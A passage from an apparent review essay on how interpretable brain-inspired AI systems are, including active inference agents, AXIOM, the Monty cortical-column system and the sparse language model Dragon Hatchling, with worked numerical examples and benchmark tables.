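- B, the transitions, gives the probability of each next state after each action. Choosing a route changes where the robot is but leaves the corridor as it was.
- C, the preferences, describes the outcomes the robot should aim for, also as probabilities: 0.9 for arriving on time and 0.1 for arriving late.

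The sensor reads "clear". The program multiplies each prior by the matching likelihood, which gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for a clear corridor and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for a blocked one. It then divides each product by their sum, 0.55. The probability that the corridor is clear rises from 0.5 to 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. Researchers in this field call such a stored probability a belief.

To choose a route, the program gives each one a score called expected free energy, G, and favours the lower score. Zaghw, Pashea and colleagues (2026), in *Renormalising Generative Models for Active Inference*, write G as risk plus ambiguity minus epistemic value. Risk measures how far the predicted outcomes are from the preferred ones. Ambiguity measures how uncertain the outcome would still be if the state were known. Epistemic value is what the agent expects to learn about its own tables, which is zero here because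 the robot's tables are fixed. That leaves

G = Σ q(o) ln[q(o)/p(o)] + Σ q(s) H(s)

where q(o) is the predicted probability of an outcome, p(o) is its preferred probability, q(s) is the belief in a state and H(s) is the entropy (uncertainty) of the outcomes in that state.

Suppose the robot always arrives on time through the corridor if the corridor is clear and never if it is blocked, while the outside route has a 50% chance of getting it there on time in either case. For the corridor, risk is 0.82 ln(0.82/0.9) + 0.18 ln(0.18/0.1), or about 0.03, and ambiguity is zero. For the outside route, risk is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or 0.51, and ambiguity is ln 2, or 0.69. If the program picks each route with a probability proportional to e^(−G), it takes the corridor about three times in four.

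| Route | Chance of arriving on time | Risk | Ambiguity | G | Probability of choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.76 |
| Outside | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 1.20 | 0.24 |

An auditor can see from this that the robot favoured the corridor because it held a belief of 0.82 that the way was clear, and that this belief came from one sensor reading. The auditor can also work out what would have happened if the sensor had reported "blocked". The belief in a clear corridor would have fallen to 0.11, G for the corridor would have risen to 1.71, and the robot would have gone outside 62% of the time.

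The tables allow predictions that most people would get wrong. Suppose someone breaks the sensor so that it always has a 0.9 chance of reporting "clear", and corrects the likelihood table to match. The reading then carries no information, so the belief stays at 0.5 and both routes have an even chance of being on time. The robot takes the corridor two times in three, rather than half the time as one would expect, because the outside route has an ambiguity of 0.69 and the corridor has none. An auditor could work out this tendency from the tables before anyone saw the robot do it.

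This small agent therefore does well on direct reading and alteration. It is simulatable and decomposable in Lipton's sense, which very few systems in earlier sections are.

If the agent learns its tables, they also show how much evidence supports each probability. The program stores counts, and each observation adds to them in proportion to the agent's current beliefs. The "clear" report would add 0.82 to the count of such reports from clear corridors and 0.18 to the count from blocked ones. Nine reports out of ten and 900 out of 1,000 both give a likelihood of 0.9, but an auditor can see that the second is based on much more evidence. A weight in an ordinary network doesn't come with such a record.

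### The case for explainability by design

Albarracin and colleagues extend their argument from these agents to AI systems in general. Their claim that a generative model dissolves the explainability problem depends partly on people having direct access to the agent's beliefs and how it updates them. It also depends on the labels given to the model's factors (the separate variables that make up its states, such as the robot's location and the corridor's condition).

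*Active Inference* (2026), a paper on measuring agency in AI systems, argues that because the agent's decision rule is always the same, strange behavior must come from wrong beliefs, unusual preferences or bad assumptions in its model. If so, an auditor would need to check only those three things, whereas the fault in an ordinary deep network could be spread over millions of weights.

The other half of the proposal concerns self-report. Albarracin and colleagues describe a model with three levels. The lowest selects actions in the world. The middle level uses the lowest level's beliefs as data and controls attention, meaning how much weight the lowest level gives to its observations. The top level infers where attention is currently directed. An agent built this way makes inferences about its own inferences, and they hope it could then report them. As a proof of concept, they cite an earlier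 simulated agent that could report its emotional states. They suggest using a large language model to turn the agent's beliefs into ordinary sentences.

Albarracin and colleagues proposed this architecture but did not build it or test whether anyone could understand it. Even if people could understand its self-reports, the reports might be inaccurate. All seven authors list an affiliation with the research lab of VERSES, which develops AI based on active inference, so they had an interest in the answer. They also expect the auditor to be "fluent in the operation of such models", which is a fair condition but excludes most people who would want an explanation.

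Ordinary networks also offer direct access to their internal states, but unlike the robot's, those states aren't labeled. The case for active inference depends on where the labels come from and whether they remain accurate.

### Names in programs

McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, criticised wishful mnemonics, the habit of giving parts of a program names that assume they work. The blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces a passage from a later paper by Melanie Mitchell in which McDermott describes a researcher who names the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". The researcher may mislead many people, including himself. McDermott advised naming the loop "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone could still be persuaded that it understood something.

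The corridor robot passes this test. Renaming its two states "state 1" and "state 2" changes none of the numbers in the calculation. A reader could still work out what each state means, because the table links the states to observations and actions that people already understand. State 1 usually makes the sensor report "clear", and a robot that takes the corridor in state 1 arrives on time, so state 1 must mean that the corridor is clear.

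This works because there are two states and a few observations. With thousands of states, most of which link only to other states, a reader would need a lot of post-hoc analysis to recover a lost name.

Learning can also make the labels on states misleading. If the starting counts don't distinguish the two states, the robot may learn to use the state labelled "clear" for blocked corridors. Its predictions would be just as good, but an auditor who trusted the labels would take blocked corridors for clear ones and clear ones for blocked. Designers can prevent this by choosing starting counts that favour the intended meaning of each label. But further learning can still change what a state predicts without changing its label, much as the weight on vaccination changed its meaning in Lipton's flu example.

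A label can also describe the model correctly when the model is wrong about the world. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) distinguishes the generative model from the generative process, which is the environment that produces the observations. If dust on the sensor makes it report "clear" in most blocked corridors, the table will still show 0.2 until the agent learns otherwise. An auditor who reads the table will understand why the robot keeps driving into boxes, which is useful, but will need outside information to discover that the table is wrong.

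### How quickly the tables grow

The corridor robot has two hidden conditions to consider. A slightly more realistic robot might keep track of six factors, such as its location, its battery and the traffic, each with ten possible values, which gives 10⁶ combinations. A full transition table gives the probability of moving from each combination to every other. This takes 10⁶ × 10⁶ = 10¹² entries for every action, and reading them at one per second would take over 31,000 years.

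Nearly all of the readability comes from assuming that the six factors change independently. Each factor then needs only its own 10 × 10 table, for a total of 600 entries per action, which the same reader would finish in ten minutes.

The independence assumption fails if the battery drains faster in some places than in others, because its next level then depends on location as well as current charge. The battery's transition table grows from 100 entries to 1,000, which raises the total for all six factors to 1,500. Each further dependence makes a table ten times larger. Even with independent transitions, a camera image that depends on all six factors needs a likelihood table with a column for each of the million combinations. Planning has a similar problem, since four possible actions at each of ten steps give more than a million sequences to score.

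Zaghw and colleagues acknowledge that in a model with no hierarchy, the states, transitions and policies (possible courses of action) become "too numerous to understand or use directly". A designer can keep the model's tables small by assuming that most things don't affect each other. The small model will be accurate if that is true of the task, but otherwise the designer has to choose between a model that people can read and one that is accurate. This is close to Lillicrap and Kording's point that the difficulty of understanding a capable system comes largely from the world it has learned about.

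Albarracin and colleagues suggest addressing the problem of scale by having standards bodies agree on shared, explicit ways of describing the world for many agents to use. This might well help, but people would be supplying more of the structure by hand, writing the labels and deciding which things affect which.

### Learned patterns in renormalising models

The alternative is to let the program build its own structure. Friston, Heins and colleagues (2024) do this in *From pixels to planning* with what they call renormalising generative models. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, is the theorist most closely associated with active inference, so this is a fairly authoritative attempt to scale it up.

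The method builds a hierarchy by finding repeated patterns. It divides an image into small patches and numbers each distinct pattern that occurs in a patch. It then groups neighbouring patches, numbers the distinct combinations, and repeats this until one group covers the whole image. The numbers indicate only the order in which patterns first appeared. Zaghw and colleagues give a small example with two pixels that can each be 0 or 1. If the pair shows (0,0), then (0,1), then (0,1) again, then (1,1), the program records the states 1, 2, 2, 3.

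Friston and colleagues first applied the method to handwritten digits, using 13 examples of each digit to build the hierarchy. The researchers labelled the ten states at the top level, one for each digit. The states below are unlabelled, with hundreds at the third level, about a thousand at the second and more than 6,000 at the first. After training on 10,000 images, the model classified 95.1% of the test images correctly. An auditor who wants to know why it mistook a particular 4 for a 9 can read the digit labels and the pixels, but has to interpret the states in between.

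To show what the states in between represent, Friston and colleagues switched one state for another and looked at how the predicted image changed. Switching higher-level states changed the whole image, while switching lower-level states changed small parts of it. They compare this to the visual cortex, where cells in early areas respond to small patches of the visual field and cells in later areas respond to larger ones. This resemblance isn't enough to identify what each state represents, because even in the visual cortex, physiologists had to record from cells to find out what they do.

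Post-hoc analysis is easier than in most networks because an analyst can draw what any state predicts. Each image also gets a score for how well the model accounts for it. Accuracy was 99.8% on the half of the test images with the best scores, so an auditor could use the scores to find classifications that deserve a second look. Both benefits come from having an explicit probability model, but they help an auditor decide how far to trust an answer more than they help to explain it.

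The researchers also built a model that plays a simple version of Pong, in which a paddle returns a bouncing ball. From 21,280 frames of random play, they kept 1,024 that led from one successful hit to the next without a miss. The program compressed these into 233 events, each lasting four time steps, and recorded which events can follow which. An event can lead to at most three others. This table makes the program's plans easier to inspect than those of most game-playing programs, because a person can work backwards from any hit and list the events from which a hit is still possible. From almost every event, a hit is possible within 16 steps.

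But the events are numbered stretches of video, so a person has to watch each one to find out what happens in it, which is feasible for 233 events. The model also does not explicitly represent the agent's actions, which are what an auditor would most want explained. It predicts a sequence of images that ends in a hit, and a separate step moves the paddle to match the prediction. An auditor who wants to know why the paddle went left will find only a prediction that it would be on the left.

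Friston and colleagues chose not to benchmark their models against other methods, so it is hard to know how much ability they gave up for this much structure. They also call the models "brittle" because the models cannot respond to events unlike any they have encountered.

Zaghw and colleagues found another difficulty when they translated the original program into another programming language. Their version reproduced the original's results on every test they ran, but they found that the program does not compute quite what the published equations describe. The equations use the average of the logarithm of an outcome's probability, while the program uses the logarithm of the average probability. If the agent has seen each of two outcomes once, the first value is −1 and the second is −0.69. With 100 observations of each outcome, both are close to −0.69, so the difference matters most when data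 are scarce.

When it builds the hierarchy, the program also passes the winning pattern to the next level as a certainty, although the equations allow it to pass on a probability such as 0.82. Albarracin and colleagues say that conventional AI fails to represent uncertainty, among other things. Nearly all large probability models rely on approximations, but an auditor who reasons from the theory may predict the wrong behaviour, and the claim that the agent's decision rule is always optimal holds only for the idealised version.

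### AXIOM

VERSES has also built an agent that can be compared with ordinary ones. *AXIOM* (2025) describes a program that learns simple video games from the pixels on the screen, without using neural networks. It has four main parts:

- The first groups pixels into objects and records each one's position, colour and size.
- The second sorts the objects into types by their colour and shape.
- The third holds a library of simple motions, such as falling or bouncing, which all objects share.
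- The fourth predicts which motion an object will follow next, and whether a reward will come, from such things as the object's type, its distance from the nearest other object and the player's action.

Each part is a collection of clusters, and the program adds a new one when no existing cluster explains an observation well enough. Every 500 frames, it tries to merge clusters of the fourth kind. For instance, it may have stored several occasions when the ball reached the bottom of the screen and the player lost points. Merging them produces a general rule that covers the positions in between. To choose an action, the program simulates how the game would continue under many sequences of actions and compares the rewards and information each would bring.

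The developers tested AXIOM on ten games of their own design, allowing 10,000 steps in each. They compared it with two deep learning agents, BBF and DreamerV3. Of the two, only DreamerV3 learns to predict how the game will develop. The scores below are total rewards averaged over ten runs. The second column shows AXIOM without the part of its objective that favors gaining information.

| Game | AXIOM | AXIOM, no information gain | BBF | DreamerV3 |
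|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −71 | −90 | −114 |
| Bounce | 27 | 8 | −1 | 14 |
| Cross | −68 | −7 | −48 | −27 |
| Drive | −49 | −32 | −37 | −45 |
| Explode | 180 | 190 | 101 | 35 |
| Fruits | 182 | 200 | 86 | 60 |
| Gold | 190 | 207 | −26 | −21 |
| Hunt | 206 | 216 | 4 | 6 |
| Impact | 189 | 181 | 122 | 168 |
| Jump | −55 | −43 | −96 | −55 |

AXIOM had a better average than both BBF and DreamerV3 in six games and tied for the best in two. It came last in Cross and Drive, although its developers write that it was ahead or level in every game. It used 0.3 to 1.6 million parameters, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. These are good results for a system with this much readable structure, at least in games made of single-coloured shapes.

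The objects' positions, colours and sizes are readable in the strong sense. The developers fixed the link between these numbers and the pixels rather than letting the program learn it, so the number for horizontal position can't come to mean something else. The program does learn the motions and the conditions that trigger them, so someone has to look at a motion and decide what it represents before the developers can describe it as, for example, "ball in free flight".

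The developers plotted the fourth part's clusters by screen position and coloured them by expected reward to show what it had learned in Impact, a game in which the player has to return a ball. A red cluster at the bottom indicates that the program predicts a penalty if the ball gets past the player. The plot is easy to understand, but like a tuning curve, it shows only the variables chosen for it. Each cluster also depends on the object's type, its distance from other objects and the action taken. The developers chose position and reward because they already knew how the game works.

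The best evidence that AXIOM is interpretable comes from an experiment in which the developers changed the game halfway through. When they changed the shapes of the objects in Explode, the program's performance barely changed. When they changed the colours, the program treated the objects as new types and had to relearn how they behaved, so its score dipped. The developers could see why, because the second part of the model sorts objects partly by colour. They had the program identify objects by shape alone until it had matched the recoloured objects to the old types, and this restored its performance.

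The developers traced a failure to a particular part, predicted that a specific change would fix it, and were right. An interpretable system should make this possible, and none of the work on the liquid driving network includes a comparable repair. However, the developers' change involved colour and shape, which they had defined themselves. They did not try to predict the effect of editing a learned cluster, which would be a much better test of whether people can understand what the program has learned.

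AXIOM also helps separate the contribution of the brain theory from that of explicit structure. Seeking information is one of the most distinctive features of active inference, since an ordinary planner would only pursue reward. Without information seeking, AXIOM's average score was higher in eight of the ten games, although many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. More importantly for interpretability, this version has the same objects, types and motions, and a person could read them just as easily. The idea that the world consists of objects that move smoothly and affect each other when they meet has a basis in psychological research on what infants expect, but a programmer could equally have taken it from physics.

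The developers say the main limitation of their work is that they engineered these assumptions by hand. They hope that later versions will infer such assumptions from data, so that the method can handle more complicated games such as Minecraft. A program that did so might be far more capable, but no one would have fixed the meaning of its variables in advance.

### Generative models made of neural networks

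Some researchers replace the tables with deep networks, an approach known as deep active inference. The agent still has a likelihood, transitions and preferences, and it can still choose actions by expected free energy, but a network now calculates each probability. An auditor could read that the agent put the chance of a clear corridor at 0.82, but would have to study thousands or millions of weights to learn why, because the labels would apply only to the networks' outputs.

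A generative model isn't enough to make an agent explainable. DreamerV3 learns a model of its world and uses it to plan, much as AXIOM does, yet the AXIOM paper presents its agent's readable variables as an advantage over conventional deep learning agents like DreamerV3. The difference must lie in the form of AXIOM's model, which has a few named variables and simple rules for how they interact. That form is a good reason to build systems like AXIOM, but it has little to do with whether brains minimise free energy.

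### Evidence from users and auditors

Experiments are needed to test whether people can use these models to understand an agent. Searches of research from 2025 and 2026 found no study that gave people an active inference agent's model and tested whether they could explain or predict the agent's behaviour.

Researchers have run such studies on ordinary agents, and the results suggest that explanations shouldn't be judged by how clear they look. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), participants saw explanations of a game-playing agent and had to identify its goal. With the two methods that mainly explain the agent's next action, they were right only 28.7% and 22.5% of the time. With one of these methods, participants consistently mistook one goal for another.

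The design of *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) would suit AXIOM even better. The researchers randomly assigned 70 people who were not AI experts to see either explanations based on a model of the agent's world or none, to test whether the explanations helped them recognise why the agent had failed. AXIOM's developers could show one group the plot of clusters and another group only recordings of the game, then ask both what the program will do when the colours change. The plot would count as an explanation only if it improved people's predictions.

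At least one study has audited the language-model interface that Albarracin and colleagues suggested. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026) attached language models to an active inference agent and found that some of the explanations were fluent but wrong. To check such an explanation, an operator would have to understand these models well enough to read the agent's own tables.

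## Monty, a system modelled on cortical columns

Like AXIOM, Monty stores what it learns about objects in a form that people can plot, but its designers took that form from Jeff Hawkins's theory of the neocortex. They work for the Thousand Brains Project, a non-profit that Hawkins created to build AI from the theory. Monty's memory of a mug looks like a mug when plotted, partly because the designers left out much of what biologists know about neurons.

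### One circuit, repeated

Different parts of the neocortex do different jobs, such as seeing, hearing and planning movements, but their circuitry looks much the same. The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle concluded that the neocortex had grown by repeating one basic unit, the cortical column. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Jeff Hawkins and Viviane Clay on the Thousand Brains Theory*, Hawkins compares a column to a grain of rice and estimates that a person has about 150,000 of them, each with 50,000 to 100,000 neurons. A column in a sensory area receives input from only a small patch of skin or retina.

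Hawkins's Thousand Brains Theory holds that even a single cortical column can learn whole objects, because the patch it senses moves. On the usual view, columns in the first visual areas detect simple features such as edges, and later areas assemble these into objects. In Hawkins's theory, as a fingertip slides over a cup, its column tracks the finger's position relative to the cup, using coordinates called a reference frame, and records the sensation at each position. Columns that sense different parts of the cup then compare results to identify it.

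The theory is contested. Rutt, the interviewer, thought that most neuroscientists accept the idea of a common circuit to some degree, but not in Hawkins's strong form. Hawkins accepts that evolution has adjusted the circuit from place to place. This dispute does not affect whether Monty is readable, since an engineer can inspect the program either way.

### How Monty stores and recognises objects

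Monty's equivalent of a column is a learning module, which gets its input from a sensor module. The sensor module takes a small patch of a camera image, 64 pixels square, along with the distance to each point. From this it works out the location of the central point and the surface's orientation, curvature and colour there. These are geometrical measurements with fixed meanings, unlike the features the liquid driving network's control neurons received.

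The learning module stores an object as a set of points in a three-dimensional reference frame. Each point has a location, the orientation of the surface there, and features such as colour. The Thousand Brains Project compares the result to the CAD models engineers use. The module learns by adding the current observation at the current location, and it changes nothing else in the memory.

To recognise an object, the module keeps a long list of hypotheses. Each one specifies an object, its rotation, the sensor's location on it, and an evidence score. Whenever the sensor moves, the program shifts the location in every hypothesis by the same amount, after allowing for the object's rotation. It then compares the new observation with the points stored near that location. A good match in orientation, colour or other features can raise the score, but only a mismatch in orientation can lower it.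 Leadholm and colleagues explain that they wanted Monty to rely on shape, as people do. The program stops when one hypothesis is far enough ahead of the rest, or after a maximum number of steps.

### Two touches on a mug

Suppose a module knows a red mug and a blue can, both 8 cm wide. The sensor is in front of the red mug, whose handle is on the right. According to *The Thousand Brains Project* (Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins, 2024), each step changes a score by between −1 and +2. In this example, assume orientation contributes between −1 and +1, and colour between 0 and +1.

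The first touch finds a red, curved wall. The program chooses the rotation in each hypothesis to align the stored surface with the observed one, so shape cannot yet favour any hypothesis. Colour distinguishes the mug from the can, so each mug hypothesis gets 1 and the can gets 0.

The program then chooses where to move the sensor. It takes the leading hypothesis (say, the mug with its handle on the right) and lines up its points with those of the best hypothesis for the can. Then it finds the point on the mug that is farthest from any point on the can. In this case, that point is the outer edge of the handle. The module sends this location to the motor system as a goal state, a description of where the sensor should be. The real program gathers more evidence before it does this.

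The first touch was at (0, 4), which is 4 cm from the centre of the mug towards the viewer. The handle's edge is at (7, 0), 7 cm to the right of the centre, so the sensor moves by (7, −4). There it detects a red surface that faces the same way as the stored handle.

| Hypothesis | After first touch | Stored at the new location | Change | After second touch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug, handle on the right | 1 | Red handle | +2 | 3 |
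| Mug, handle on the left | 1 | Nothing | −1 | 0 |
| Can | 0 | Nothing | −1 | −1 |

A person can check every part of this. The sensor module's message gives the location, orientation and colour of each touch. The hypotheses and their scores show that the mug led after the first touch only because of its colour. The goal state shows why the sensor moved to the right, and the stored models show why the second touch ruled out the can. The Thousand Brains Project's talk *Looking Inside Monty's "Brain"* (2025) demonstrates tools that display much of this in the real system, including single hypotheses, their paths over the object and their evidence over time.

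The same information is enough to predict the effect of a change. If someone had painted the mug blue, the can would have led by 1 to 0 after the first touch. The same second touch would still have put the right-handled mug ahead by 1 to 0, because the wrong colour cannot lower its score. If someone had instead deleted the handle from the stored mug, both mug hypotheses would have finished on 0 and the can on −1. Monty would have favoured the mug on colour alone and been unable to determine which way it was facing.

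Two modules can reach the same result without any movement if one sensor is on the mug's wall and the other is on its handle. The first module works out where the second sensor should be under each of its hypotheses. It sends these locations to the second module, which adds evidence to any of its own hypotheses that agree. The developers call this voting. Two modules that favour "mug" support each other only if they also agree on where the mug is and which way it faces. In Clay and colleagues' design, modules exchange only the identities and poses (positions and rotations) of objects, never the stored models. An auditor can therefore read each vote as a proposal about a particular object in a particular place.

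### Tests on 77 household objects

Leadholm's team published the first measurements of Monty's performance in July 2025. They used a simulator that presented 77 common household objects one at a time. During training, Monty scanned each object in 14 orientations, and the researchers supplied the object's name and true orientation. Monty then had to identify the object and its orientation itself.

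| Test | Correct object | Median rotation error |
|---|---|---|
| Orientations from training | 98.6% | 0° |
| With sensor noise | 95.1% | 3° |
| New orientations | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| New orientations, with noise | 88.1% | 6° |
| New orientations, with noise, every surface blue | 73.1% | 7° |

The blue test is a rough check on predictions made from the scoring rule. Painting everything blue cannot lower the right object's score, but it removes the evidence from colour and may add misleading evidence for objects that really are blue. A person would therefore expect Monty to do worse without failing completely, and its accuracy fell from 88.1% to 73.1%.

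Goal states and voting mostly made Monty faster. With a finger-like sensor that followed the object's surface, goal states raised accuracy from 95.6% to 96.4% and reduced the median number of steps from 30 to 28. Adding voting modules reduced the number of steps considerably and left accuracy about the same.

The researchers also compared Monty with vision transformers, deep networks that apply a language model's attention mechanism to images. They kept Monty's sensor in one place for this comparison, so it could not look behind the object. After one view of each object, Monty correctly identified about 50% of them in new orientations, compared with about 30% for a transformer trained from scratch and 1.3% for random guessing. After eight views Monty reached 88%, although its average rotation error was still 46°. A transformer pretrained on 14 million images identified the objects about as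 well as Monty but was much worse at judging their orientation.

When the models learned the objects one after another, Monty lost only a little accuracy on the earlier ones, while the pre-trained transformer overwrote much of what it had learned. This matters for interpretability because an engineer who has checked Monty's model of a mug does not have to check it again after Monty learns a fork.

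These comparisons are informative but not quite equal, because Monty's designers built three-dimensional geometry into the program, whereas a transformer has to learn it from pictures. The researchers say they were not trying to prove Monty superior to all other learning systems. They also left out moving objects, objects made of other objects, and learning without labels.

The best evidence that Monty's internal states mean what they appear to mean comes from symmetrical objects. If Monty goes long enough without being able to distinguish between several rotations of an object, it reports them as equivalent. To check these reports, the researchers turned the stored models to the reported rotations and measured the average distance between neighbouring points. The rotated models were nearly identical, so the rotations Monty reported were hard to tell apart.

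They did not edit a stored model and predict the consequences, as in the example of the missing handle. They also did not test whether people who saw Monty's hypotheses could predict its mistakes. Both experiments would be easy to run on a system like Monty, and would be better evidence of interpretability than a clear picture of a mug.

### Why the designers left out the neurons

Monty contains no simulated neurons. The Thousand Brains Project explains in its FAQ that it has not yet included several pieces of lower-level neuroscience:

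- Hierarchical temporal memory (HTM) is an earlier model, from Hawkins's company Numenta, of how cortical cells learn sequences.
- Sparse distributed representations are patterns in which only a few cells out of a large number are active at once.
- Grid cells fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves, and together indicate where it is.
- Active dendrites are branches of a neuron that can recognise patterns in their own input.

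The developers wanted to keep the first systems interpretable. They also wanted to describe new algorithms in intuitive terms, which they think leads to faster progress. They would consider adding the missing elements later, but only if these offered a clear advantage.

Monty's designers avoided the kind of code that grid cells use, in which activity repeats at regular spacings. Monty records a position along a line as a number, such as 7 cm. If one group of cells instead repeated its pattern every 3 cm and another every 5 cm, each group would indicate only the remainder after dividing the position by its spacing, so 7 cm would become (1, 2), 8 cm would become (2, 3) and 10 cm would become (1, 0). This code needs only eight cells to distinguish 15 positions, but a person looking at the cells could not tell that 7 and 8 are neighbours without knowing the spacings and doing some arithmetic.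 In a brain, someone would first have to discover the spacings by recording from the cells.

The project's explanation deserves a lot of weight because it goes against the project's interests. Its engineers concluded that adding these pieces of biology would make their system harder to understand, whereas an organisation that promotes AI built on the brain's principles would presumably like to say that every such addition makes the system clearer. This is a practical judgement, not an experimental result, and it applies mainly to the first generation. Clay and colleagues say that they deliberately freed parts of Monty from biological constraints, and that neural components that are harder to understand may later replace those parts.

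The team replies that Monty's abilities come from the theory's principles, which it keeps even though it leaves out the neurons. Leadholm's group attributes Monty's fast learning to two parts of the theory, reference frames and a simple form of associative learning. According to the FAQ, neurons probably do bind information to points in a reference frame, whatever mechanism they use.

This position is consistent, but it makes the brain's contribution to readability hard to isolate. Reference frames make Monty readable because they are ordinary coordinates, which engineers have used for centuries. The FAQ acknowledges "deep connections" with the mapping methods that robots use to navigate, and says that Monty's list of hypotheses clearly resembles one of them, the particle filter. Local learning makes changes easy to find, but they are also easy to find in any database, with no modelling of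 the brain.

The theory's most distinctive contribution is the idea that each module should model whole objects. A person can inspect one module in Monty and find a complete model of a mug, whereas a deep network spreads its knowledge of a mug over many layers. A robotics engineer might well have built one large map instead, so in this case a claim about the brain led the designers to a readable structure they might otherwise have missed.

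### From 77 objects to a human cortex

The largest system of this kind reported since then is Montyll (short for "Monty low-level"), a variant of Monty that puts HTM networks into the learning modules. In The Thousand Brains Project's *A Thousand Brains on a Thousand Chips* (2026), Xavier, a master's student at ETH Zurich, presents the system and describes scaling it to 2,500 modules, roughly the size of a cat's cortex, with millions of neurons and billions of synapses. He wanted to see how well it would run on different kinds of chip, so he measured computing performance, not recognition or interpretability. He chose HTM partly because the project's long-term goals mention it, which suggests that larger systems may well bring back the detail that the first generation left out.

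Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, is pessimistic about interpreting such a system at human scale. He distinguishes the parts of the brain that learn during life from the innate parts that supply drives and reflexes. In an AI built the same way, programmers would write the innate part, so people could read it. The learned part would be a vast, unlabelled world model. One entry might correspond to a neighbour's dog, but it would consist of links to many other unlabelled entries, with nothing to identify it as a dog.

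If Byrnes is right, engineers could know exactly which drives they had given a system and still be unable to find what it had learned about the people those drives concern. Monty has a roughly similar division between innate and learned parts. Its rules for following a curved edge or choosing a goal state are innate, and anyone who reads the code can understand them, while its knowledge of mugs and forks comes from experience.

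Lillicrap and Kording's point that a compact learning rule need not produce a compact model applies to Monty as well as to deep networks. Monty's rule is even simpler than backpropagation, since it amounts to storing what the sensor detects at the current location. Yet after learning 77 objects, Monty had about 4 million parameters, or some 52,000 per object. People understand Monty's model of the mug by plotting these numbers, not by reading them, because they can take in thousands of points at once when the points form a familiar shape.

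Plotting the models would become slow at human scale. In a forum discussion under The Thousand Brains Project's *Major Milestone Alert*, someone replying for the team guessed that one module might learn between 10 and 100 objects. Xavier estimates that the human neocortex has 200,000 modules, which would mean 2 million to 20 million stored models. A person who looked at each for one minute, day and night, would need between four and 38 years. If the models stayed as large as Monty's, together they would contain between 100 billion and a trillion numbers, about as many as a large language model.

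Having repeated modules would not shorten this work much. *The Generalist Brain Module* (2025), a paper on networks inspired by cortical columns, points out that repeated modules can either share parameters or have different ones. The simulated fly's columns behaved alike, but Monty's modules learn different things even though they run the same algorithm. Examining one module therefore shows how the others work, but not what they have learned.

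### Do shared reference frames solve the problem?

The best answer to Byrnes is that Monty's learned structure is easier to interpret without labels than the one he describes. Every module stores its knowledge in the same format, as features at locations, and the axes always represent directions in space. A person could plot the points stored for a mug and recognise it even without the name "mug". Labels from a designer, like those in active inference agents, would be convenient but not essential.

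The common format also helps with the connections between modules. Every module reports poses in one coordinate system centred on the body, so an engineer can combine reports from a camera and a fingertip. Modules that vote must also use the same identity for the same object, so once a person has identified a mug in one module, the label should apply in every other module that votes on mugs. This would greatly reduce the number of models to examine. A module for cars could store "wheel" at four locations, and an auditor who had identified the wheel could read the car as a list of parts.

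This may be enough for a robot that handles household objects, but it is less convincing for a system that learns everything a person does. People currently help keep the reference frames consistent. The starting point of an object's frame is arbitrary, and Clay and colleagues' voting method assumes that the modules learned the object together. In the July 2025 experiments, the trainers also supplied the names and true orientations. If two modules learned a mug separately and without labels, one might store it as object 12 and the other as object 40, with different starting points. The modules would need some way to discover that these were the same object before they could vote on it, and an auditor would also need a way to match them.

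Many of the stored objects might also have no name. The team says in its FAQ that it does not know what the "whole objects" in the first visual area of a real brain would be. It expects them to be three-dimensional structures that recur in the world, more complex than an edge but not necessarily things like mugs. A person could plot such a structure and still not know what to call it, as often happens with features that researchers find in ordinary image networks.

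Monty could also become harder to interpret as it learns more objects. It currently makes a new model for every new object, and the computation it needs for recognition grows in proportion to the number of objects. Leadholm and colleagues hope to slow this growth by merging models and reusing parts. The forum reply also suggests giving each module a fixed capacity and letting performance decline gradually once the module is full. It cites earlier work on grid cells in which this decline began at around 70 objects. These are sensible ways to save memory, but a model shared by several objects is harder to interpret than a model of one mug. Superposition creates a similar difficulty in ordinary networks.

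The biggest gap concerns abstract ideas. According to the theory, people also use reference frames for subjects such as mathematics and society, and neuroscientists have some evidence that grid cells can represent abstract spaces, such as the range of an object's properties. But Monty's frames are easy to read because their axes are the three dimensions of physical space. Nobody knows what the axes would be in a frame for debt or loyalty. If the system learned them itself, people would have to work out what the axes meant before they could learn anything from a plot of the points.

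## Language models given brain-like sparsity and layout

Monty cannot yet represent an idea such as debt, but a language model has to. In September 2025, Pathway presented a language model called Dragon Hatchling, which its developers describe as biologically plausible and designed for interpretability. They found a connection in it that strengthens when a text mentions a currency. Two months later, OpenAI published language models whose workings people could follow in much more detail. OpenAI's researchers had removed nearly all the connections, and they did not invoke the brain to justify this. Both projects rely on sparsity, so comparing them helps show whether Dragon Hatchling's biological features make it easier to interpret than sparsity alone would.

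### A memory made of synapses

*The Dragon Hatchling* (Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues, 2025) describes a network of neurons with two kinds of connection. Fixed connections hold what the model learned in training. The others, which the paper calls synapses, change as the model reads and act as its short-term memory.

The synapses follow a Hebbian rule. When activity in one neuron comes just before activity in another, the synapse from the first to the second grows by the product of the two activities. Suppose neuron A has an activity of 0.5 and neuron B then reaches 0.6. The synapse from A to B grows by 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. If it started at zero, then the next time A reaches 0.5, A adds 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 to B's input. Kosowski and colleagues compare a synapse to a temporary rule of inference, "if A, then consider B". A strong synapse makes the model more likely to follow that rule while reading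 the current text, whether or not the rule is true.

A neuron's activity is never negative, and only about 5% of neurons are active at a time. Both properties could make the model easier for a person to read. Positive activities can show how strongly each of several concepts is present without cancelling out. Sparse activity means that any one synapse rarely changes. If two neurons were each active for one character in 20, independently of each other, both would be active for only one character in 400, so a change in their synapse would probably have a specific cause in the text.

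Activity also falls when the text is predictable. Kosowski and colleagues trained a model on sequences in which a random eight-letter word appeared eight times in a row. In the second layer, between 4% and 7.5% of neurons were active while the model memorised the word, but only about 2.5% during the repetitions. An analyst could use a burst of activity to find where the model is taking in new information, but would still have to work out what that information is.

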